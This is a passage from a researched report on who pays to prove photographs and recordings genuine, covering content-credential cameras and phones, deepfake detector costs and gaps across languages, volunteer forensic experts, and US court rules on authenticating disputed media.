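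Nikon then withdrew the certificates, along with the credentials on the pictures these customers had signed. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* reproduces the email in which the company apologised to the customers who had been "among the first to explore this new feature". Someone who photographed an important event that week had to find another way to prove where the picture came from.

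The suspension prevented new customers from getting certificates but did less to stop dishonest owners. PetaPixel reported that synchronising a camera with Nikon's cloud removed its certificate, so existing owners could keep signing if they never synchronised.

Online checking tools continued to accept the signatures. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. The following spring, Golaszewski and colleagues reported that one approved tool still marked an AI image signed by a Z6III as valid, another marked it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. Stout notes that Nikon's service had not returned as of 2 December 2026.

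Canon's caution looks more sensible after this episode, although limiting sales to news agencies would not have fixed either cause of the trouble, the flaw in the camera or the tools that ignored the revocation.

### Phones that sign by default

Google's Pixel 10 phones, launched in August 2025, attach Content Credentials to every JPEG photo from the built-in camera app. The owner doesn't have to pay a licence fee or prove a connection to a newsroom. Lynch and Hanna explain that Google avoided tying certificates to user accounts because that would have left a record on its servers linking people to their certificates. The app has the highest assurance level, Level 2.

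In May 2026, Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* announced that video signing would reach the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 within weeks, and that Instagram would start to label photos and videos shot on Pixel phones. If Google kept to its schedule, the owner of a second-hand Pixel 8 can now sign video, but an individual with a new Sony α7 V cannot.

Samsung's position is less clear. Android Authority says Samsung follows the same standard as Google, but a company can do that by labelling pictures its AI tools have edited, without signing ordinary photographs. Only signing ordinary photographs would help the bystander. The safest course for a Galaxy owner is to check C2PA's public list of certified products.

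When a picture has no credentials, Google Photos adds them only if the user saves an edit made with AI, according to Google. A bystander with an older phone could therefore get Google's signature on an AI-edited version of a picture but not on the original, though the signature would disclose the edit.

### Why Level 2 depends on security hardware

If a camera app kept its private key in an ordinary file, anyone who took control of the phone could copy the key to a laptop and use it to sign AI-generated images. A checking tool could not distinguish those images from the phone's real photographs. A security chip prevents this copying by generating and using the key internally, so the key never has to leave the chip.

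Google's certificate authority also needs evidence that the chip exists. An app can't provide it, because someone who has modified the phone's software can make an app report anything. The evidence has to start in hardware that the software can't rewrite, so on a Pixel the chain of checks begins when the phone starts up. C2PA warns applicants in general that they may have to present such hardware-backed evidence to get a certificate.

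These checks exclude three groups of phones. Cheap phones may lack the chip or its software interfaces. Old phones may have the hardware but no longer receive security updates, and Google's authority can check how recently each phone received one. Modified phones fail because they no longer run a certified version of Android.

Some journalists and activists replace the software on their phones to escape tracking, or to keep an old phone secure after its maker has stopped supporting it. A forger would also want to modify a phone's software, and a check for certified software treats them all the same way. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that a signature can be no more reliable than the phone's operating system, so Google could not simply waive the check for people with good motives.

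A high price doesn't guarantee Level 2 either. According to Lynch and Hanna, in September 2025 a mobile app could reach it only on Android, which ruled out every iPhone.

Failing to reach Level 2 doesn't exclude a phone from the trust list, because a certified app can also sign at Level 1. But an editor whose checking tool shows the level could decide to accept only Level 2, and might have good reason to after reading about key theft. The newspaper would then refuse the bystander's Level 1 signature even though C2PA trusts it.

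Reading credentials requires much less than producing them. Google Photos can display them on any phone running Android 8.0, released in 2017, or a later version. The owner of a cheap phone can therefore view other people's credentials but not produce any. This matters most in countries where such phones are common.

### Apple's separate scheme

Apple's Reference Image, which arrived with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026, signs image data even earlier, in the camera sensor itself. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) describes the process. Each sensor generates its own private key on the production line and never releases it, and Apple certifies the matching public key. When the owner chooses Reference mode, the camera restarts in a state that prevents the sensor from altering any pixels. The sensor signs the raw data together with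 the earliest time it could have taken the picture. The phone's security chip signs details such as zoom and exposure, and a time-stamp added soon afterwards sets the latest possible time.

The result works like a film negative that the owner can choose to develop later. If they do, the phone sends the data to Apple's servers. The servers confirm that the sensor and the phone belong together, process the picture just enough to make it viewable, and add Apple's signature. That signature is the same for every user, so it reveals nothing about who took the picture. The owner can edit the normal version freely, and anyone who doubts it can compare it with the signed reference version.

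Gregory, who works at WITNESS and received a briefing from Apple before the launch, calls this the most reliable capture method so far for ensuring that a photo shows reality. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks test for photographs of screens. The checks use an AI model that Apple keeps private. If photos from one sensor differ too much from what the hardware should produce, Apple can revoke every image from that sensor. An honest owner with a faulty sensor would presumably have to persuade Apple of the mistake without seeing how the model assessed the photos.

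The phone starts at $1,199, according to Apple (2026), and the mode is optional. At launch, the mode was unavailable in China, for what Apple calls regulatory reasons. Owners in the European Union could then develop and view reference images but not capture them.

A bystander in Chicago has a different problem because a tool that relies on C2PA's trust list has no basis for accepting Apple's signature. Apple lets other companies' apps display reference images on its own operating systems, so a stranger with an Android phone may have to find somebody with a Mac to view one.

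### What a free app's signature is worth

Human rights groups were building signing apps long before phone makers took an interest. About fifteen years ago, WITNESS and the Guardian Project, which develops secure mobile software, began work on the tools that became ProofMode. Gregory recalls that people were dismissing real footage from Syria and elsewhere as fake. The two groups argued for a "proof mode" on every camera and took the idea to the big technology companies, including Apple in about 2016, but they were too early.

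ProofMode is free and runs on phones that people already own, but its value to a stranger depends on certification. Golaszewski and colleagues refer to ProofMode Verify as a conforming checking tool. C2PA treats products that read credentials and products that create them as separate categories, so a picture taken with the camera app gets a trusted result only if that app has also been certified.

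Otherwise the picture can be valid without being trusted. That may be enough for activists who regularly supply the same few newsrooms, because each editor can add them once to a private list of trusted signers in a checking tool. This doesn't help a bystander the editor doesn't know.

Certification would bring its own costs. If an app had, say, 10,000 users and each took two photos a year that needed a time-stamp, the app would use up even the larger of SSL.com's two advertised free allowances by the end of June. It could save money by relying on time-stamps from the phone itself, but only newer phones can make them.

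### The cheapest trusted photograph

The table compares the main options as of early December 2026. Device prices are for the United States and exclude lenses. Several are launch prices, so current prices may differ.

| Device | Device price | Licence | Who may sign | Region | Result in a C2PA checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone already owned, with a free app | $0 extra | None | Anyone | Wherever the app is available | Trusted only if the camera app is certified |
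| Google Pixel 10 | $799 (August 2025) | None | Any owner | Wherever Google sells it | Trusted, Level 2 |
| Apple iPhone 18 Pro | $1,199 (September 2026) | None | Any owner who opts in | At launch, not China; no capture in the EU | Not covered; uses Apple's signature |
| Sony FX30, or nine dearer models | About $1,800 (2022) | $24.99 a year | Individuals, for still images | Varies by country | Trust not guaranteed with the default certificate |
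| Nikon Z6III | $2,697 (September 2025) | Service suspended | Nobody new | None | Should fail, but tools disagree |
| Canon EOS R5 Mark II | $4,299 (2024) | Paid; price not announced | News organisations | Europe, Middle East and Africa first | Depends on the certificate |
| Leica models with signing | Several thousand dollars | None | Any owner | No separate limit announced | Depends on the model's certificate |

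Of these devices, the Pixel 10 is the cheapest that gives any owner a trusted signature without further conditions. It may now cost less than $799, because Google launched its successor in August 2026 (Simons, 2026, *The Google Pixel 11 series is here*). Cheaper certified phones may also exist, since C2PA keeps adding products to its list.

The real cost of signing depends on what a person would have bought anyway. Someone who already planned to buy a Pixel pays nothing extra. If the bystander would otherwise have bought a $200 phone and keeps each phone for four years, choosing the Pixel in order to sign pictures costs an extra $599, or about $150 a year. A professional who already owns an eligible Sony camera pays $121 a year for the licence and the middle Camera Verify plan. In this case the bystander, who has less money, pays more to be able to sign than the professional does, even though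 Google doesn't charge for signing.

### What a higher price buys

Spending more than the price of a Pixel buys a better camera and sometimes better evidence. Sony's depth data can help expose a photograph of a screen, although Stout notes that the system's results are inconclusive in some conditions. Apple's method protects the pixels from the moment they leave the sensor. Canon takes the date and time from the camera's internal clock and does not guarantee that they match the actual time of capture. A Pixel costs less and its protected clock is more reliable, at least while the phone stays switched on.

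The C2PA signature has faults that no camera maker can fix alone. Golaszewski and colleagues, whose team includes a researcher at the US National Security Agency, carried out what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard. Part of it used formal methods, which test mathematically whether a protocol can do what its designers promise. They conclude that C2PA achieves neither of its two stated security goals, which are to reveal tampering with the credentials and to reveal changes to the protected parts of the file.

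Some of the faults affect the information an editor most wants. The team found that an adversary could replace a picture's time-stamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp. They also changed the location recorded in a photo from a Pixel 10 Pro, and an approved checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. Google had left the location outside the protected part of the file. The standard allows this so that people can remove such details for privacy, but the team argues that additional signatures could allow removal without allowing forgery.

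Signed pictures can also start failing checks as they age. The Arizona Secretary of State's office published one that passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers blame such failures partly on expired certificates. A device that adds a trusted time-stamp at capture should help, and Sony gives photographers a tool for adding one afterwards. But a time-stamp offers less protection if someone else can swap it.

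The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard each incorporated some of the team's suggestions, but the team says version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns. Some of the proposals, such as requiring every checking tool to look for revoked certificates, would cost photographers nothing and would improve the signature from a $799 phone as much as the one from a $4,299 camera.

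Until that happens, the team advises against relying on C2PA for high-stakes uses, including journalism and legal evidence. Canon and Sony built their services for journalism. An editor who follows the advice will still have to call the photographer to check a picture, even if it was taken with an expensive camera.

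## Access to detection tools and forensic experts

Suppose the editor calls the bystander, who sounds honest but has no further proof, while the police department still insists that the picture is computer-generated. The editor will probably consider running it through an AI detector. The term "AI detector" covers three different checks, only one of which is expensive.

### Three checks sold under one name

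The editor can look for Content Credentials on a free website. The signature either matches the file or doesn't, although approved tools can disagree about the result, as the Nikon case showed.

The editor can also check for a watermark that an AI company hides in its own generator's output. Google's Gemini chatbot checks images for Google's watermark for free. A match is strong evidence that Google's generator made the picture, but if Gemini finds no watermark, another company's generator could still have made it.

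Checking for credentials and a watermark can't show that the bystander's picture is real. The picture has no credentials because the phone was too old to sign it, and no watermark because it wasn't AI-generated, but many fakes also lack both.

The remaining check is detection itself, in which software compares the file with patterns it learned from examples of real and generated media. Someone has to decide how far to trust its estimate and keep retraining the software as new generators appear, and both jobs cost money. Newsrooms can already read credentials and look for some watermarks for free, so a newsroom shopping for a detector should find out which check a product performs.

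### What a subscription buys

*Investigate suspicious audio, video + images in your browser*, which the commercial detection company Reality Defender published in June 2026 or later, offers one user 1,000 scans a month for $399. It doesn't give the billing period. If the fee is monthly, a year costs $4,788 and each scan costs about 40 cents. Reality Defender also sells annual contracts through Amazon's software marketplace, at $10,800 for 36,000 scans (30 cents each) and $25,500 for 120,000 (21 cents each), but the customer has to pay for the whole year in advance.

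This is cheap for an insurer that screens thousands of claims a month, but a newspaper has much less to scan. If the twelve-person local outlet in the earlier example checked ten disputed clips a month, it would pay about $40 per clip and spend half a percent of its revenue on the subscription.

The free plan allows 50 scans a month, but only through an interface for software developers. The pricing page limits the plan to images, but Reality Defender's *Deploy Deepfake Detection With Just Two Lines of Code* also includes audio. Fifty image scans would be plenty for the editor with the bystander's photo, if someone at the newspaper can write the code.

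*TRIED*, a report for WITNESS (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), warns that paid tools are not always reliable. It also reports a complaint from researchers that free or cheap tools tend to become more expensive once many people depend on them. Reality Defender leaves the final judgement to the customer's own analyst, whose salary is a separate expense.

Universities offer another free option. The University at Buffalo's *UB’s DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (2024) reported that many of the best detectors were available only to researchers. Siwei Lyu, who runs the university's media forensics lab, said that journalists and police often had to ask a specialist for help. The lab responded by putting several detection algorithms on one public website. The site, the University at Buffalo's *DeepFake-o-meter*, describes these algorithms as research prototypes and warns that their results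 may be inaccurate or inconsistent.

Inconsistent results are a problem for anyone without an expert to consult. Journalists in Mexico ran two versions of a picture of President López Obrador, one showing him with the drug trafficker known as El Chapo, through several public detectors. The results conflicted, and one detector flagged the original photo as manipulated. Specialists with better tools settled the matter, anlen and Wojciak report, but most newsrooms don't have access to them.

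### What became of TrueMedia

For part of 2024, newsrooms could use a more capable service for free. TrueMedia.org, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, opened its detector to news organisations in April and to the public in September. GeekWire's *TrueMedia.org plans to shutter and open source its AI deepfake detector* describes a team of about 15 people, including volunteers and interns, who built six detection models and combined them with tools from partner companies. Uber co-founder Garrett Camp backed it through the Camp.org foundation.

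*We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025) announced the closure of TrueMedia, a service that had analysed more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips. Users lost access after 13 January 2025. Its founder, Oren Etzioni, told GeekWire that the high cost of maintaining the service was one reason for the closure. The group had considered raising more money or becoming a business, but neither fitted its charter. Etzioni had also planned TrueMedia as a project for 2024, and election fakes had not appeared on the scale he feared.

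So lack of money was only part of the reason. But it was odd to time the end of a service for elections worldwide to an American election, since fact-checkers were dealing with suspected fake phone calls around elections in Bolivia and Iraq later that year.

Two weeks after the closure, TrueMedia released its detection models and website code under a licence that permits commercial use (*Open source release*, 2025). Georgetown University then took over the project, and GeekWire reported that it would be back online before the end of 2025. TrueMedia now says it is in closed beta with a waitlist. It promises results from several detectors and a check by its own forensic staff, and Camp.org still supports it. Anyone can download the old code, but a journalist who wants the staff to check a clip has to apply for access.

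### The detection equity gap

WITNESS uses the phrase "detection equity gap" for the difference between what detectors can do technically and how useful they are where people need them most. In *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*, WITNESS technologist shirin anlen (2025) describes tools that were designed for English, fast internet connections and laboratory conditions, and that break down on noisy recordings in other languages, in places with few resources.

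Dubawa, an African fact-checking organisation, says that some paid tools are good at checking manipulated audio but that many newsrooms can't afford them (Agunwa and Cobbinah, 2025).

A donated subscription would not fix a detector that handles the local language or dialect poorly. In Cambodia, a leaked recording appeared to capture a former prime minister ordering an assassination, and some detectors could not analyse it because they did not support Khmer. Wojciak and anlen (2025) report in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that experts had similar trouble with Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic dialects, which were missing from the training data. Reviewers who didn't speak the language had to rely on the software's score, so they couldn't spot its mistakes.

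Training data can also leave out certain kinds of people and events. Experts who examined popular sets of training videos found mostly white faces. This made detectors more likely to label videos of other people as fake, according to anlen and Wojciak. Many detectors look for faces, so they are ineffective on footage of an explosion or a fire. The software failed on a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's civil war because nobody had trained it on radio conversations.

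Even a detector with suitable training data may receive a bad copy. Messaging apps compress files and strip out information, and people then record the screen with another device. Both remove traces that detectors rely on. Some experts refuse to analyse files below a certain quality to avoid giving a misleading answer.

When an audio file is poor, experts can compare the voice with authentic recordings of the same person. In a Bolivian case, a team of experts generated an artificial version of the businessman Marcelo Claure's voice and compared it with the disputed recording. This takes rare skill and enough genuine speech. A president has given hundreds of speeches, but this kind of tool was useless for a disputed clip involving a local journalist in Venezuela because too little public material existed. The bystander would have the same difficulty if someone disputed a recording of the bystander's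 voice.

People also need help interpreting a detector's results. In 2021, people in Myanmar suspected that a video of a detained politician accusing Aung San Suu Kyi of corruption was a deepfake. Some tried an online detector, which reported with more than 90% certainty that it was fake. WITNESS thought the video probably wasn't a deepfake. The users didn't know when the detector was reliable and had no expert to ask. WITNESS concluded that open tools without this kind of support are "more dangerous than useful".

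### Experts who work for nothing

WITNESS set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 to give journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups access to experts in media forensics. They send in a suspicious file, and the experts analyse it and explain what they found. More than forty experts have donated their time and software.

The force handles far fewer files than TrueMedia did. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, from an association of investigative journalists, says that about 40 experts analysed dozens of clips during the pilot year and investigated six important cases in depth, four of them audio. The force can matter a great deal in an individual case, but newsrooms could not send it every picture from a march.

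WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* breaks down the cases from roughly the first two years. Africa accounted for 30% of them, Asia and Europe for 28% each, and Latin America for 14%. Audio made up 64%, video 31% and images 5%. In 36% of cases, some of the most advanced detection tools failed to produce a reliable result. In 33%, the experts used other methods, such as studying metadata or tracing related accounts.

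The overview doesn't give the number of cases, so these percentages could come from a fairly small sample. They also aren't failure rates for detectors in general, since people tend to send the force files they couldn't resolve themselves. But a newsroom with ordinary software would presumably do even worse on the same files.

About a third of the cases involve genuine media that politicians or confused viewers have called AI-generated, according to WITNESS (2026). In these cases, the experts have to show that the file wasn't AI-generated or manipulated. A detector can flag a badly generated hand as evidence of manipulation, but no corresponding mark proves that a picture is genuine.

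### A speech in Ghana and a phone call in Bolivia

During Ghana's 2024 election campaign, a video showed Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the governing party's candidate for vice-president, promising small-scale miners that he would return their seized excavators and let them work in peace. The promise was highly controversial because illegal mining has badly damaged Ghana's forests and rivers. His campaign team quickly said the video was doctored.

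According to Agunwa and Cobbinah, the broadcaster GHOne asked two sign-language interpreters what the interpreter on stage had signed, and the two gave different answers. Journalists then compared videos of the speech from several angles and found the same words in all of them, but the campaign still claimed manipulation. The newsrooms lacked the tools and expertise for a forensic examination, so they went to the response force.

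Four teams of experts examined the footage and found no evidence of AI manipulation. Two of the teams ran detection software, which detected nothing. The experts relied mainly on the scene itself, because they thought no generator at the time could produce a full-length speaker from several angles with lips, sound and hand movements perfectly synchronized. The campaign did not respond to their findings.

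The conclusion was surely right, but the argument for it will not hold for long. By December 2025 Wojciak and anlen described generated videos with long, coherent scenes and synchronised speech. A campaign that disputed similar footage today could at least say that a generator might have made one of the angles. Several independent recordings would still be good evidence, and in this case journalists had found them before they contacted the experts.

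The Bolivian case involved only audio. In 2025 a recording circulated of a supposed WhatsApp conversation in which the former president Evo Morales planned to disrupt the elections. The force received only a recording of the leaked file playing on another device, which had lost some of the detail that detectors use. Another weakness was that the software's training data lacked Bolivian Spanish.

A native Spanish-speaking linguist studied the rhythm and grammar of the speech, which helped the experts confirm that the recording was authentic. Morales is a famous politician whose speech is easy to study, and the fact-checkers could call on an international network that included the right linguist. A fact-checker with an equally bad copy, but of an unknown speaker using a less common language, would probably have got an inconclusive score.

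### What the TRIED checklist rewards

WITNESS used cases like these to write TRIED (Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection), a checklist for companies that build detectors. Its criteria include whether a detector works on the files people actually share, explains its results and is accessible to its intended users. The checklist also covers fairness between groups, regular updates and how well the detector fits with other ways of checking a file.

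Developers score their own products on about 60 questions. They get three points for meeting a requirement, two for a justified plan to meet it later, and one for explaining why they don't meet it. The stated maximum is 177 points. A detector with more than 143 counts as "truly effective", and one with 107 to 142 as "moderately effective".

The scoring is generous. A developer who had met none of the requirements but had a justified plan for each would score about 120 points and could call the detector moderately effective. Only one question covers affordability, so a detector that no local newspaper could afford would lose at most three points. The checklist includes a question on whether developers test for accuracy but sets no minimum, so a detector that is usually wrong could in principle still do well on documentation, language coverage and affordability.

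The checklist is more useful as a list of questions for a salesperson. An editor can ask whether the training data included compressed files from messaging apps, which languages the detector can't handle, and when it was last updated. If the salesperson doesn't know, that is also useful to learn before buying.

### The price of a false alarm

Neither WITNESS nor the AI Incident Database measures how much less accurate detectors are for a Khmer speaker than for an English speaker, or for a dark-skinned face than for a light one. WITNESS's evidence consists of individual cases, which show only that the problem exists. The database's *Incident 801*, based on one 2024 magazine article, reports lower accuracy on content from outside the West but gives no error rates.

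Researchers have done more to test how well detectors work on unfamiliar fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) collected deepfakes that circulated in 2024 and found that leading detectors were significantly less accurate on them than on older academic test sets. The *MNW benchmark* (2025), built by Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS, contains more than 50,000 items from a wide range of generators. Its developers say that most detectors still don't reliably recognise fakes across different generators. Both findings support WITNESS's complaint about training data, but neither shows how much error rates differ between populations.

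The size of the gap in the example below is therefore an assumption. Two newsrooms each scan 1,000 clips, of which 50 are fake. The first newsroom's language and files suit its detector, which catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. The second uses the same product on compressed clips in a language missing from the training data, and the detector catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 15% of genuine clips. In each newsroom, an expert then spends two hours checking each flagged clip, at $75 an hour.

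| | Well-served newsroom | Badly served newsroom |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught, out of 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Genuine clips flagged, out of 950 | 47.5 | 142.5 |
| Total alarms | 92.5 | 177.5 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 49% | 20% |
| Expert hours | 185 | 355 |
| Cost of expert time | $13,875 | $26,625 |

Even with the good detector, about half the alarms are false, because genuine clips outnumber fakes 19 to one. In the second newsroom, four out of five alarms are false. It spends $12,750 more on experts than the first newsroom and still misses ten more fakes.

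The software costs both newsrooms the same. A thousand scans fit within Reality Defender's $399 plan, so a charity that donated the subscription would cover less than 2% of the second newsroom's total bill. Better training data would save it far more, because the second newsroom would need 170 fewer hours of expert time if the detector worked as well there as in the first.

The newsroom pays for those hours if it employs the experts, unless several newsrooms pool the cost. The response force's specialists are unpaid when they donate their time, and in a lawsuit the parties may have to hire their own experts. Often nobody does the work. The people who filmed genuine clips then lose out, because an editor leaves the clips unpublished when the software flags them. There are about 48 such clips in the first newsroom and 143 in the second.

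An expert can sometimes clear up a false alarm quickly. In 2025 a detector flagged a video used as evidence in a case against protesters in Georgia. The response force's experts saw that someone had made ordinary edits, blurring parts of the video and circling an important detail in red. A lawyer with only the detector's result might have accused the other side of fabricating evidence.

The reliability of a detector's results also depends on the proportion of fakes among the clips scanned. If an editor scans only suspicious clips, half of them may be fake. With the same assumed error rates, 95% of the first newsroom's alarms would then be correct, and 82% of the second's. But clean results, which the bystander is hoping for, would be less reliable. About one in ten would be wrong in the first newsroom and one in four in the second. A police department could fairly point out that a clean result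 from the second newsroom's detector proves little.

### Can open models and AI assistants close the gap?

Some of these costs may fall without help from charities. TrueMedia's models are free to download. Open-source detectors improved significantly when researchers retrained them on real-world deepfakes, as anlen and Wojciak note, so a university in Phnom Penh could in principle adapt one to Khmer. Wojciak and anlen also see audio detection moving towards models that work equally well in every language. A general AI assistant can already translate a forensic report or suggest how to find other footage of a march, which helps a reporter who is new to this work.

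But free detection tools need constant upkeep. TrueMedia released its models in January 2025, before the video generators Veo 3 and Sora 2 came out, so the models' training data could not have included fakes from either. Somebody has to collect new examples, retrain the models and pay for the computers that run them. TrueMedia had 15 people and a wealthy backer and still found the service expensive to maintain.

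Open detectors also help forgers, who can test a fake privately and alter it until it passes. WITNESS and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, discussed this problem with journalists and activists from Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa in 2021. Many participants were inclined to let trusted organisations control access. They also wanted some open tools, partly because a country's dominant media company may be too close to its government to be a trustworthy gatekeeper. No policy can fully satisfy both concerns, because a forger can also use any tool that a village reporter can use without permission.

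AI assistants have a mixed record as detectors. Gemini's success in NewsGuard's tests was limited to Google's own images, and The Decoder reported that ChatGPT failed to spot 92% of fake videos. Newer models may well do better, but editors should test a current one on local clips of known origin before relying on it.

Cheaper tools would narrow the gap in price, and probably in language. They would be less help to an editor who needs someone to defend the finding. In Ghana the campaign had already dismissed several matching videos before the experts became involved. The newspaper that publishes the bystander's picture may face the same kind of denial from the police department. It can put the department's objections to a forensic examiner, who can explain the method, answer questions in public and admit to a mistake. If the newspaper has only a chatbot's opinion, the department can seek a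 different one from another chatbot.

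## Who bears the cost of proving evidence genuine in court

Suppose the man in the bystander's picture sues the city, and his lawyer offers the picture as evidence. The police department tells the judge, as it told the newspaper, that a computer generated it. Unlike an editor, who can drop a disputed picture, the judge has to rule on it, and someone has to pay for whatever evidence the judge needs to do so.

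The party with the burden of proof must persuade the court, but someone else may bear the expense. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recounts *DeMissie v. Ford*, a federal case in Nevada in which a man who had clashed with casino security claimed that someone had inserted fake speech into the recordings. He had the burden of proof, and he offered a brief jolt in the footage and his own belief. The casino's owner still submitted a report from a forensic analyst, the police supplied a declaration from a systems administrator, and the judge reviewed the footage. The man lost, but the other side had to pay for an expert to answer his weak claim.

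A rule can also change the expense of authentication without changing the burden of proof. The side that offers a recording always has to show that it is genuine. That may take a day off work if the judge will accept the word of someone who was there, but it takes thousands of dollars if the judge insists on a forensic examiner.

### The cheap ways to authenticate a recording

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. The judge does not decide whether the recording is genuine. A bystander who testifies that they made the recording and saw what it shows will normally meet the standard.

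Since December 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) have let a written certificate replace a live witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that an electronic system, such as a security camera, produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, which the person signing usually checks by comparing the hashes of the copy and the original. The other side must get notice and a chance to object.

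These certificates save the most money for organisations that already employ someone qualified to sign them. A security company can reuse the same form in every case, while a person with one phone video will usually find it easier to testify than to get a certificate.

Neither certificate settles a dispute about a deepfake. Matching hashes show that the lawyer's copy is identical to the file on the phone, but the hashes would also match if the file on the phone were fake. A Rule 902(13) certificate also doesn't prevent an objection that the system's output is unreliable, as Judge Jesse Furman's committee points out in a draft note (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

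### When one side says "deepfake"

Iowa's Supreme Court kept the cost of authentication low in *State v. Amyda* by holding that a woman's testimony was enough to authenticate a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept, according to *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026). She had received the video, but police never recovered the device that recorded it or established the file's digital history. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defendant's lawyer pointed to news about deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

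The prosecution still had to convince a jury. The defendant claimed at trial, without support, that the video was a deepfake, and Iowa's Court of Appeals treated the claim as a question of how much weight the video deserved. A party who expects such a claim may hire an expert even though the rules don't require one.

Judges can limit such arguments. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defence because its lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". That precedent would help the man suing over the bystander's picture, though the plaintiff in *Lee* got the ruling only after a full trial.

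New York's highest court appears to have taken a more expensive approach. According to one dissenting judge, the majority required testimony from a video authentication expert to rebut a deepfake claim unsupported by evidence. A second dissenter, Judge Troutman, asked how anyone could now authenticate a video if matching its details to a witness's observations was not enough. Dissenters have an incentive to make a majority's ruling look bad, but Daniel Capra, the law professor who serves as the federal committee's reporter, also read the decision as putting the burden on the party offering the video.

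The guidance for Canadian judges is closer to Iowa's approach. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, describes non-binding guidance that judges should neither accept a deepfake claim merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it without consideration. It cites *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

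### The draft rule on suspected deepfakes

The federal committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) that would divide the burden of proof between the parties. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. If that party succeeds, the other side would have to convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

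The first step protects an honest person from a bare accusation. The second removes the cheapest defence, since under the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough. Capra reasons that a good fake can fool someone who knows the speaker's voice. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a federal court in Virginia accepted that kind of testimony about a disputed phone call.

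The draft's cost to honest people would therefore depend on how easily a challenger can get past the first step. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Capra, in a memo of 15 September 2026, proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the chain of custody and the absence of the original file. A lawyer can point to several of these without hiring anybody.

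In May 2026 the committee decided that an amendment was not warranted for now. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a Federal Judicial Center survey reported a deepfake challenge. Brinsa observes that such a survey misses fakes that nobody questioned. In one Texas case, an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment, and the committee learned of it only because a judge mentioned it in a survey response.

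The survey also left out state courts. These courts hear most eviction and family cases, so the people least able to pay for an expert are likely to appear there. One Virginia state judge called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

The committee discussed deepfakes again on 15 October, but the draft has not become a rule. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI evidence project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

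### Rule 707 and the backup expert

Proposed Rule 707 covers AI output that a party openly offers as AI output, without an expert, when the same opinion from a human would count as expert testimony. The rule wouldn't apply to a phone video, because a video is not an opinion. It probably would apply to a deepfake detector's result on that video.

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May 2026 it held the rule back and redrafted it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

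The redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its result. It would allow other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances. A litigant who could afford a month of detector scans but not an expert would rarely be able to use the result.

That may be the right outcome, given how often detectors fail on compressed or unfamiliar files. But the Justice Department, commenting on the earlier draft, warned that a party without an expert could face a challenge when it was too late to hire one, because civil courts usually make parties name their experts early and hear challenges to evidence much later. The department noted that very few litigants can afford to hire an expert just in case.

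The department also worries about organisations that use the same tool in many cases, because they would have to defend it repeatedly and one loss could hurt them in all their other cases. This is a fair concern, but a crime laboratory can reuse its validation studies and experienced witnesses, which a tenant who goes to court once cannot do.

### Louisiana puts the duty on lawyers

Louisiana now requires attorneys to exercise reasonable diligence in authenticating evidence that may be false or artificially manipulated. The requirement comes from House Bill 178, which took effect on 1 August 2025 as Act 250, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *HB178* (2025). Mondaq's *AI Meets the Courtroom* (2025) quotes language covering a lawyer who "knew or should have known" that evidence was false and offered it without disclosing this.

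This duty doesn't change who has the burden of proof, but it moves some of the expense to an earlier stage. A careful lawyer will now ask who recorded the video, inspect the original file and perhaps consult an examiner before anyone has objected. The client will probably pay for that time. The duty applies to attorneys, so it doesn't directly bind a tenant who appears without one. However, a legal aid office with hundreds of clients has to meet the same standard as a large firm.

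### Paying for an expert

Forensic media examiners in private practice set their own fees. They commonly charge a few hundred dollars an hour and ask for part of the money in advance. A disputed video may require an examination, a written report and a day in court.

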